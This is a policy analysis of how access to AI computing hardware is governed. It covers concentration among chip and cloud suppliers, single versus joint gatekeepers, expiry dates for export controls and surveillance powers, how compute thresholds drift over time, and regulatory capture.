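| Layer | Largest supplier | Approximate share | Main alternatives |
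|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | None |
| Contract chip-making | TSMC | 71% of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Samsung, 7% |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix | 60%, mid-2025 | Samsung and Micron |
| AI chips | Nvidia | 80–90%, 2025 | AMD; chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves |
| Cloud computing | Amazon | 29%, third quarter of 2025 | Microsoft, 20%; Google, 13% |

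The chip-making figures are estimates by the research firm TrendForce, the memory figure is from Counterpoint, and the cloud figures are from Synergy Research Group. Nvidia's share is a rough range, since analysts disagree about whether to count chips that cloud companies make for their own use. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher than 71%. The cloud figures cover all cloud services, so shares of the market for renting AI chips may be different.

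The layer with the fewest suppliers matters most. Suppose each of the four layers has one supplier, which wrongly refuses a developer with probability 0.1. The developer is then wrongly blocked in at least one layer with probability 0.344. With two independent suppliers in every layer, both would have to refuse to block the developer, and the probability falls to 0.039. If three layers have two suppliers and the fourth has one, it is 0.127, and most of the remaining risk comes from the single supplier. A new cloud company therefore helps developers little if every cloud company's chips come from the same factory.

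Sastry and colleagues count this concentration among the properties that make compute governable. They also list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, and that risk is hard to avoid when governance relies on this concentration.

People may build alternatives once a gatekeeper uses a chokepoint to refuse them. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. A former congressman who voted for the change writes in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the US arms regulations. He uses the example to argue against new chip controls, and says that the existing ones have helped Huawei. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

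Counting chips exaggerates how good an alternative Huawei is. In March 2026 Khawam described its chips as well behind Nvidia's and cited forecasts that China would produce the equivalent of roughly 450,000 H200s that year. Huawei makes an American refusal less final for a developer in Shanghai, but it is less useful to a developer elsewhere who needs a large cluster soon.

### Many clouds under one licensing authority

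If Amazon turns away a start-up in Lisbon because of its credit record, the start-up can try Microsoft or Google. But switching providers doesn't help when the refusal comes from a rule that all three must obey.

A Shanghai developer who wants 800 H100s could ask cloud companies in Norway, Brazil and India. Each would need authorisation from BIS, so three refusals might reflect a single decision by BIS. The same developer could still try several companies for 500 chips, because that is below the threshold. Even before the November rule, BIS required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies with Chinese parents anywhere, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Counting cloud companies is therefore a poor way to measure plurality unless one also checks whose permission they need.

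Sometimes two independent governments control the same sale. Khawam reports that Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 in 2025, had them pause orders for the H200, and later granted conditional approvals while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips too. Selling an H200 to a Chinese company thus required approval from both Washington and Beijing. By May 2026, none of the chips that Washington had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped. American licence terms caused some of the delay, but this is roughly what one would expect when two governments that distrust each other must both approve a sale.

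The Match Act would reduce the number of governments that decide independently on chipmaking tool exports. Japan and the Netherlands now license these tools themselves. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* describes the Act as compelling allies to stop selling such tools to China. A Chinese factory would then face three licensing authorities with one policy. Supporters would say this is the purpose, because a single lax ally can defeat a control that everyone else enforces. They are right about wrongful approvals, but Tokyo and The Hague would also have to repeat any mistake Washington made about a particular factory.

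### A veto for Congress over sales

The AI Overwatch Act would make Congress a second gatekeeper for chip sales to China and a few other countries. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the bill, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. He compared it to existing rules on foreign sales of military equipment, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

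The version Mast offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), divides data-centre chips into two groups. Chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more, along with some slower ones, need a licence if the buyer is from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia. At least 30 days before approving a sale, the Commerce Department must send two congressional committees the application and the proposed licence. It must name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the buyer will not help a hostile military. Congress then has 30 days, or 60 over the summer, to block the sale by joint resolution. The department must refuse licences for chips rated at 21,000 TPP or more, and for newer chips above much lower limits, so Congress does not review those sales. An H100, rated at about 15,800 TPP, would be in the group Congress can review.

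A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The president's own department would have approved the sale, so he would probably veto the resolution. Congress has had the same power over arms sales for half a century. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval, none of which stopped a sale.

Arms sales get most of their scrutiny earlier and informally. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, and if a senior member places a "hold", the department generally waits and negotiates. But it can ignore a hold, as it did in February 2025 over $8 billion of arms for Israel. Khawam doubts that similar informal practices would develop around a bill written to restrain an administration that dislikes the bill.

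Another bill would have given Congress a much stronger role. U.S. Congress' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (2025) would have allowed a sale to China only if the Commerce Department approved it and Congress then passed a joint resolution in favour. Inaction by Congress would therefore have blocked a sale, whereas under the Overwatch Act it lets the sale go ahead.

Both bills add a check on approvals but not on refusals. The section that Mast's June text would add to ECRA neither lets Congress examine a refusal nor requires the department to report one. If Congress were a full second gatekeeper with the same one-in-ten chance of corruption, the chance of a wrongful approval would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, but the chance of a wrongful refusal would rise from 0.1 to 0.19. Some refusals would be automatic. Until two weeks after the administration delivered a national AI strategy, the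 department would have to refuse every application in the reviewable group within one business day.

It makes sense to worry more about approvals than refusals when the buyer is a hostile army. Still, the department could send the same committees a quarterly list of refusals with reasons, which would cost little and might reveal a pattern of favouritism.

The June text would also exempt approved American cloud companies from chip licences in most of the world, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips and at least half of their computing power in the United States. The department would only have to "consider options" for allied companies. The operator in Johor would still need a licence, while an approved American competitor next door would not. Malaysian customers might be able to buy more compute, but more of it would belong to companies that one government can instruct.

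Members of Congress were still revising the bill in late November. Lau and colleagues report that under the new draft, China could never buy the most powerful chips or use them remotely.

### Three signatures a week

Buterin designed his pause switch so that nobody could use it selectively. In *d/acc* (2025), industrial AI chips need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The only condition on those bodies is that at least one must have no military affiliation.

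The scheme might give each body a private key for signing and store the matching public keys on every chip to check signatures. Once a week, each body would sign a short message that gives the date and doesn't mention any chip. Each signature is just a string of characters that anyone can copy, and every chip would accept the same three.

The bodies cannot block a single owner. If they refused to send the signatures to a company in Lagos, that company could copy them from one in Oslo. The bodies might still try to authorise only one owner, by announcing a pause and secretly passing the week's signatures to a friendly army. Buterin's optional blockchain proof would prevent that, because everyone else would have the signatures too.

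Buterin worries most about exemptions. He expects any safety law to exempt the government's own armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of a catastrophe. A chip that checks three signatures has no mechanism for making exceptions, unlike a law that orders data centres to shut down, which can list them. He also objects to export controls because they restrict only the side considered untrustworthy, and he would rather limit everyone equally.

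The protection only covers chips that contain the component. A state with its own chip factory could leave the component out of its army's chips, and Buterin relies on random inspections to catch this.

A more basic objection is that any one of the three bodies can halt everything. As with any set of joint gatekeepers, this makes one kind of failure much more likely than the other. If each body is independently corrupt with probability 0.1, the chips run through a real emergency with probability 0.001 but stop for no good reason with probability 0.271.

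Accidents alone could stop the world's AI chips. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing to sign in any given week, perhaps because of a strike or a lost key. If all three signatures were required, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be about 1 in 7. If any two were enough, it would be less than 1 in 6,000.

A government that controlled one of the three bodies could also use its veto as leverage, threatening to withhold the signature until it got what it wanted on trade or a border. Buterin argues that the ability to pause would by itself do developers little harm. That seems true while everyone trusts the signatories, but less so once a company has to plan a six-week training run around six separate votes.

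Requiring only two of the three signatures would remove the single veto, but two corrupt bodies could then keep the chips running through an emergency. The probability of that many being corrupt is 0.028. As a compromise, two signatures could keep the chips running for a month while the third body explains its refusal. A determined body could still force a pause, but the delay would be a serious weakness if the danger were days away.

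All these figures depend on the three bodies being independent, but Buterin's only condition is that one of them not be military. Three United Nations agencies, for example, would have largely the same member states, and a few large donors might sway all of them.

### Who may rewrite a chip's rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees raise the question of independence in a different form. Whoever holds the private key that signs rule updates can decide what every chip of that type may compute, even years after its sale. There are several candidates for that role:

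- *The chip's designer.* Nvidia already writes the software that runs deep inside its chips, so this would be the easiest arrangement. It would also give one company power over its customers, some of whom compete with it, and the US government could order it to sign.
- *A national regulator.* Responsibility would be clear, but foreign owners would be running chips whose rules another country could change overnight.
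- *Several governments.* Five of them might each hold a key, with any three needed for a change. At a one-in-ten chance of corruption each, a corrupt majority would have probability 0.009.
- *The parties to a contract.* The owner would be one of them and could veto any new rule. This suits two companies that share a cluster, but a regulator could never impose a limit that the owner disliked.

The third option is similar to multiparty control over risky training runs, which Sastry and colleagues list among possible ways to enforce AI rules. It would probably suit a treaty best. If the United States and China both had to sign off, neither could secretly loosen the rules for its own developers or tighten them for the other's.

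Updates can change the processor's software as well as the rules it applies, and whoever can replace that software can make it ignore the rules. Five governments guarding the rule key would achieve little if Nvidia alone could install new processor software. Both kinds of update would have to require the same three signatures, but that would slow urgent security repairs. If the US and Chinese governments were not speaking, a known flaw might remain unfixed in every chip.

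The quorum for adding a restriction can differ from the quorum for lifting one. Requiring four signatures to add a restriction and three to lift it, for example, would favour owners. Policymakers who feared dangerous training more than overreach would set the higher quorum for lifting restrictions.

### The case for one gatekeeper

A single gatekeeper makes responsibility clear, because a refused company knows whom to persuade and voters know whom to blame. When several bodies share a decision, each may check less carefully because it expects the others to catch mistakes. The November rule is a small example of blurred responsibility, since BIS issued it but says others wrote it.

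One gatekeeper is also quicker than several. At the committee vote on the Overwatch Act, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, warned that "Congress is not a good regulator". He wanted Congress's review moved to the start of the application process so that it would not hold up chip production.

Alternative gatekeepers also let applicants look for the most lax one. If there are ten, each corrupt with probability 0.1, a dangerous applicant who tries them all succeeds with probability 0.65. The real risk could be higher, because applicants learn which gatekeepers are lax, and a gatekeeper that earns money from approvals has an incentive to become lax.

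The objection that customers will shop around for approval is strong, but it applies only to alternative gatekeepers, any one of which can approve a request. Joint gatekeepers, which must all approve, make wrongful approval much less likely than a single gatekeeper does. Alternative gatekeepers could share a minimum standard, such as a list of checks that every cloud company must make before renting out a large cluster. Sharing a blacklist would be riskier, because one company's mistaken refusal would lead all the others to refuse the customer too, and the gatekeepers would no longer be independent.

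Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found that several overlapping authorities often manage fisheries and irrigation systems well. But fishers who allow overfishing soon catch fewer fish themselves. When a cloud company rents computing power to a dangerous developer, most of the harm may fall on strangers, which is another reason to want a minimum standard.

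Knowing who is responsible is of little use if nobody can act on it. BIS is clearly in charge of licences, yet no court can correct it when it mistakes one company for another. Joint gatekeepers could keep responsibility clear by publishing how each one voted and why.

Requiring approval from two of three independent gatekeepers leads to fewer wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals than relying on one. The main arguments for a single gatekeeper are therefore that it is faster and that real institutions may never be independent enough. Both concerns are reasonable in an emergency but weaker for an ordinary licence, which already takes BIS more than a month on average.

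### Scores for plurality

A regime scores 2 if no single body or government can grant or refuse compute on its own. It scores 1 if independent bodies share only one of those powers, or share them only for some decisions, and 0 if one government holds both.

US export licensing scores 0 because the departments that vote on licences all answer to the president. The Overwatch Act might raise the score for sales to China to 1, but only barely, because a veto is likely, and it would not help the operator in Johor.

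Customer checks score 1. If one provider refuses a customer, another may accept them, but the Secretary of Commerce could bar that customer from every US provider at once.

The treaty cap also scores 1. Neither the US nor China alone could lawfully allow a training run above the cap, but either could still stop any run on its own territory.

| Regime | Who can grant | Who can refuse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
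| US export licensing | One government | The same government | 0 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Any provider, unless the Secretary has banned the customer | Each provider for itself; the Secretary for all | 1 |
| Chip Security Act | The Secretary, who approves the mechanism | BIS, through later licences | 0 |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Whoever holds the update key | Whoever holds the update key | Unspecified |
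| Buterin's pause switch | Three international bodies together | Any one of the three | 1 |
| Treaty cap on training | No state alone, above the ceiling | Each state, on its own territory | 1 |
| Domestic licences | One agency | The same agency | 0 |

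## Expiry dates and scheduled review

A company that has failed to win approval from any gatekeeper can still hope that the control itself will expire. But most powers over compute have no expiry date, and some of the existing dates disadvantage the company.

Four kinds of thing can expire: the statute that creates a power, a rule an agency makes under it, a decision against one party, and a permission. People become freer when a restrictive statute, rule or decision expires, but less free when a permission does.

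| What expires | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | The agency loses its power | The Export Administration Act of 1979 |
| A rule | The restriction ends, though the agency can write another | A chip threshold with a two-year life |
| A decision against one party | That party can buy again | A listing under EU sanctions on Russia |
| A permission | The holder has to stop | A BIS export licence, normally valid for four years |

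In US export control, ECRA and the Entity List stay in force unless Congress or BIS changes them, but licences usually expire after four years. Four years is long enough for a single shipment, but a data centre that needs BIS's authorisation to keep renting compute to a Shanghai developer would presumably have to apply again.

By contrast, the EU's listing of Nayara lapses unless it is renewed. All member governments must agree to renew the EU's lists of people and companies linked to Russia's war, and the decision has come up every six months since 2014. The governments have kept renewing the lists, but in March 2025 Hungary refused to agree until the others dropped a few names.

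A simple model shows how much the default matters. Suppose busy officials have a 1 in 5 chance of acting on any given matter each year, whatever its merits. A permanent control that no longer makes sense then has about a 1 in 3 chance of surviving another five years. If it expired every year unless renewed, its chance would be about 1 in 3,000. But a control that people still needed would disappear just as fast, and so would a permission that its holder had to renew each year. The case for a sunset provision is that officials don't act at random, because supporters of a useful control can usually find the votes to renew it, while the few companies harmed by a useless one may never get enough votes to repeal it.

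Under Buterin's pause switch, signatures last only a week, so the chips' permission to run expires while the restriction stays in place. If the three signing bodies dissolved, the chips would stop for good. A sunset provision would instead end the restriction, through a date built into each chip after which it no longer needed the signatures.

With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a rule update could either block training runs above some size until the end of 2028 or permit them until then. Both need a clock that the owner cannot change, because owners would want to set it forward to escape a limit or back to extend a permission. An expiring limit in a chip might be more reliable than one in a statute, because officials could extend it only by signing a new update.

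### An export law that lapsed without ending

US export control laws had expiry dates for most of their history. Congress passed the Export Control Act in 1949, intending it to expire in 1951, but then renewed it largely unchanged for almost 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The law that replaced it in 1969 required the government to tell exporters why it had refused them a licence.

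From the 1970s, Congress often missed the deadline. When the 1969 Act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in place under a wartime trade law. His successors did the same under the law on economic emergencies whenever the 1979 Act lapsed. Emergency powers were the legal basis for the whole system from 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001.

The lapses had some effect. The short revival in 2000 came in an Act to increase penalties for violations, which suggests that the emergency powers had not been an adequate substitute. Exporters also had a better chance of getting into court under the emergency law than they have now, though they still needed licences. The president could decide for himself whether to keep the emergency powers, because an emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, which he can do by publishing a notice.

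ECRA, a permanent statute, replaced this arrangement in 2018. Adding an end date to ECRA would probably achieve little by itself, because a president could turn to the emergency law again. Congress would also have to forbid using other powers to continue a lapsed control, and provide that refusals and listings end with the statute.

### Eighteen months of an abandoned rule

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Low-risk countries could buy chips fairly freely, embargoed countries could buy almost none, and the rest could buy up to a limit. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, more than 18 months later.

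A Polish cloud company that wanted 2,000 H100s during those months would formally have needed a licence or some other authorisation. Poland was in the middle tier, where an exception for small orders let each buyer get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. In practice the company could have bought the chips, and BIS would have found it very hard to punish anyone for relying on its own announcement. But BIS normally has five years to bring a penalty case, and a cautious bank might have wanted more than a press release before lending money for the chips.

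The company also could not know what the replacement would look like. The Diffusion Rule had created some permissions as well as restrictions, including an authorisation for trusted data centres. According to National Law Review, these permissions ended when BIS rescinded the rule. Nobody could sensibly have built a business on them after May 2025. Companies still had to obey the older chip controls, and BIS had to clarify that these were still in effect.

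WilmerHale points out that the limit for the small-order exception was more than twice the new 12 million TPP threshold. The old limit applied to purchases, while the new threshold applies to access by companies from listed countries. A Polish company with no such customers is better off under the new rule, but one that bought its chips in 2025 to rent them to a Chinese developer may need a licence by February.

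An ordinary sunset provision would have helped only if its term had been short. A two-year term would have ended after the Diffusion Rule had already been rescinded. A better fix would be to give agencies a deadline of, say, 90 days to repeal or reinstate a rule after announcing that they won't enforce it.

### A surveillance power that keeps expiring

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is an example of how repeated end dates affect a security power. It let intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, under procedures that a special court approved each year. Like chip controls, it relied on private companies and mostly affected people who could not vote in American elections.

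| Congress acted in | New end date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Created the power |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | The date |
| December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | None (stopgap) |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Rules for searching the collected messages; limits on FBI searches |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | None (stopgap) |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | More checks on FBI searches; wider collection |
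| April 2026 | 30 April, then 12 June 2026 | None (stopgaps) |

The first renewal of the FISA Amendments Act was routine. The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2012) considered changed the law's expiry year from 2012 to 2017. President Obama signed the extension one day before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the FISA Amendments Act*.

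Later renewals were harder. In 2017 Congress needed a few more weeks and used a spending bill to give itself the time (Kahn 2017, *The Year in Review*). In 2024 the Senate passed the renewal just after the midnight deadline. *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, says the renewal's two-year term was the shortest up to then.

These deadlines produced reforms. Congress has generally changed the law through renewals, according to Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 Act banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and required extra approval for searches involving politicians or journalists. But renewal also gives a chance to those who want to expand a power, and the same Act added drug trafficking to the purposes of collection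 and extended the duty to assist to more companies.

In 2026 Congress failed to agree on renewing FISA Section 702. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that a five-year extension collapsed in April. The House then passed a renewal to 2029 in a bill that also banned a central-bank digital currency, and the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. After another failed House vote on 11 June, the power lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms.

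Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The court had approved a year of surveillance on 17 March, and the law lets such approvals run their full term, so the power lasts in practice until March 2027 (Brennan Center, 2026). Companies that refused to cooperate risked fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection.

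Six days before the lapse, two Republican Senate committee chairmen also suggested drafting an executive order to fill any gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Presidents did something similar when the export laws lapsed.

Letting existing approvals continue after a law expires can be sensible, because it gives legislators time to debate renewal without an emergency. For compute, a similar clause should protect licences, so that a data centre does not lose its authorisation because Congress missed a vote. If the clause also kept refusals in force, the control would continue to restrict applicants after it had expired.

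### Why fixed thresholds drift

A threshold can become outdated without anyone changing it, because chips keep getting cheaper. The cost of a fixed amount of computing power after t years is roughly

cost(t) = cost today / gᵗ

where g is the factor by which computing per dollar grows each year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. They found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, which makes g about 1.32. For chips used in machine-learning research, it doubled about every two years and one month, so g was about 1.40.

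The 750 H100s in the November rule would rent for about $3 million a month at the 2024 price that Sastry and colleagues used. Starting from that figure, the same 12 million TPP would cost:

| Years from now | Monthly rent if g = 1.32 | Monthly rent if g = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 2 | $1.7 million | $1.5 million |
| 5 | $750,000 | $560,000 |
| 10 | $190,000 | $100,000 |

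After 11 to 14 years, renting 12 million TPP would cost about as much as renting 16 H100s does at the 2024 price, which many university departments could afford. Shortages could slow this down, since rents don't always follow the cost of making chips. If today's rent were half as high, everything in the table would happen only two or two and a half years sooner.

In the 1990s the US government restricted sales of fast computers to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. For some buyers the limit was 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. In August 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose faster versions exceeded that limit. The government had already announced a higher limit, but a 1997 law made it wait six months while Congress reviewed the change, which kept the outdated limit in force for longer.

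Better training methods have the opposite effect. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Over time, a fixed threshold would then cover more ordinary customers and miss more of the capable models.

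A formula cannot simply replace review, because someone has to decide whether the November threshold is meant to spare small customers or to catch capable models, and that decision may change. To keep the threshold at $3 million a month, BIS would have to raise it to about 16 million TPP after one year and 48 million after five. To keep it at the same level of capability, BIS would have to lower it to about 4 million after one year.

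Sastry and colleagues want regulators to revisit controlled technologies periodically. With annual reviews, the cost of computing at the threshold would fall by about a quarter between reviews. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, but it schedules general evaluations of the law only every four years. Over four years, the cost of that much computing would fall by about two-thirds, and at the estimated rate better methods would cut the compute needed for a given performance 64-fold.

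The European Commission can change the Act's 10²⁵ threshold if it thinks this necessary, but the Act sets no date by which it must do so. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. If either did object, the threshold would remain, since it has no expiry date, and changing it would take new legislation.

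### Waiting, lobbying and routine renewal

One objection to expiry dates is that people will wait them out. A developer subject to a two-year pause could spend the time collecting data and testing ideas on small clusters. When the pause ended, the same money would buy about 1.7 times as much computing, so the developer might quickly recover some of the lost progress. Legislators can also wait for a more favourable vote. In November 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged colleagues to renew section 702 before the new Congress met, because the next version would be "very different". Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, so reformers had good reason to delay.

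Renewals also attract lobbyists. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiry dates help legislators raise money from the companies that want an extension. A chip rule that expired every two years would give Nvidia and its rivals a similar reason to keep lobbying Congress.

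Others object that renewal becomes a formality. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Britain passed a "temporary" law against terrorism in 1974 and kept successive versions of it until 2001. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) surveyed American states that had put end dates on their agencies. About a dozen of the 36 states that adopted such laws had repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and mostly closed minor bodies.

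The first and third objections weaken each other, because a developer gains by waiting only if the control is likely to end, and it won't end if Congress renews everything. The evidence supports the worry about routine renewal more strongly, especially where the holder of a power renews it alone, as presidents do with emergencies. But legislatures sometimes let a power expire. In 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing two police powers from its 2001 anti-terrorism law, though Parliament restored them in 2013.

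It seems best to give thresholds, decisions, permissions and the statute itself different lifespans. Thresholds go out of date fastest, so they could expire every two years unless the agency published fresh reasons for them. Decisions against named companies could last a year, which would have made BIS review its decision on Changji Esquel before the court ruled on the case. The statute could last about seven years, because constant doubt about the whole system would make it hard to plan a data centre. Permissions should last at least as long as the work they allow, with an automatic extension if the agency answers a renewal request late.

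The statute would also need a separate renewal vote, because a legislator who wanted to change a control renewed through the defence bill would have to vote against the whole bill. Section 702 may be renewed through the defence bill. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### Scores for expiry

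A regime scores 2 if its power to refuse compute ends on a set date unless someone other than the gatekeeper renews it. It scores 1 if only part of the regime has such a date, or if the executive can renew the power on its own. It scores 0 if the power continues until someone ends it. A review clause without an end date adds no points, because officials can carry out the review and change nothing.

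Customer identity checks score 1 because the 2024 proposal for them relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, which ends each year unless the president renews it. Presidents have routinely renewed it.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill seems to end its testing programme seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it, and would have the Energy Department propose a permanent system in the meantime. The Center for AI Policy's model bill would create a permanent agency. Domestic licences therefore score 1 overall, though the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might score 2 on its own.

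The draft treaty seems to run indefinitely, so a state that objects could only withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent in 1995, but only alongside commitments to stronger regular reviews and a ban on nuclear tests. Requiring a similar decision in a compute treaty would give smaller states some leverage over the United States and China.

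| Regime | What ends if nobody acts | What continues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licensing | Individual licences | ECRA, the chip rules and the Entity List | 0 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The emergency behind the 2024 proposal, unless the president renews it | Providers' own policies | 1 |
| Chip Security Act | Nothing evident | The duty to fit a mechanism | 0 |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Depends on how the rules are written | Depends on how the rules are written | Unspecified |
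| Buterin's pause switch | Permission to run, every week | The need for signatures | 0 |
| Treaty cap on training | Nothing evident | The cap | 0 |
| Domestic licences | The Senate bill's testing programme, after seven years | The model bill's agency | 1 |

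## Resistance to capture

A control that expires every two years can still last for decades if the people who benefit from it win every renewal. They might be companies it shields from competitors, or officials who like having something to bargain with. Capture happens when they steer a regulator away from its public purpose and towards their own.

### A theory and a stricter test

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic account by the economist George Stigler, argues that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry often prefers regulation to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, while control over entry keeps them out. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion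 in cash if they had not expected to share it with every new refinery.

Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for lorries. In the early 1930s, when American railways were losing short-distance freight to lorries, Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for those that served only one. Stigler found that limits were looser in states where farmers owned more lorries, where railways mostly hauled freight too far for lorries to compete, and where the roads were better. Together these three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled lorries.

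Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but many later writers copied his method of inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture too easy to find. They discuss an 1892 letter in which a railway lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a client not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway commission, because such bodies come to take the railways' view as they age. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one lawyer expected them to. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son, which is reason for the police to question the son but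 not enough for a jury to convict him.

Their book asks anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it.
2. That policy moved away from this and towards the interests of the accused.
3. That the accused meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

The first is the hardest, because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, an online magazine, looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. For chips, that statute is ECRA, which aims to keep American technology from strengthening hostile armies and to advance US foreign policy. The second aim is so broad that an official can justify almost any decision with it.

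### Who might want to steer a chip regulator

Regulated firms usually want weaker controls. Nvidia opposed the Gain AI Act and its priority for American buyers, for example, as Roll Call notes.

Other companies may want stronger controls because they profit when others face barriers. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon backed the Gain AI Act, which would have given them priority over foreign customers for Nvidia chips. Both companies buy enormous numbers of these chips. Pressure could also come from outside the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of universities, lawyers, health-care companies and the media, any of which might try to use a central AI regulator to protect themselves.

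Officeholders can also exploit a control by charging for permission or trading it for something else they want. The legal scholar Fred McChesney described a version of this in 1987, in which politicians threaten a costly rule and companies pay them not to impose it. Carpenter and Moss define capture as a shift towards the regulated industry, so calling this capture extends their idea, but their three questions work just as well with a president in the industry's place.

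A remedy for one kind of capture can leave another unchanged or make it worse. For example, banning former Nvidia staff from BIS would reduce the industry's influence but would not restrain a president who wanted to sell licences.

### What experts have seen companies do

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Most of the experts worked in US government, universities or think tanks, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. Each expert saw a list of ways to influence policy and said which ones mattered most.

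| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by shaping which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Funding or promoting academics | 10 |
| Controlling what officials know | 9 |
| Relying on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

One common way of setting the agenda was to tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China. An interviewee also described companies trying to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Because a threshold is a single number, changing it can exempt a company from a whole regime without anyone having to argue against the regime.

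Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of them thought such barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The study records what well-placed people believed in early 2024, before any of the chip deals described below. It would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing that a particular rule was captured, and isn't presented as doing so. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.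 News articles are a good source of leads, but they over-represent what journalists find worth reporting.

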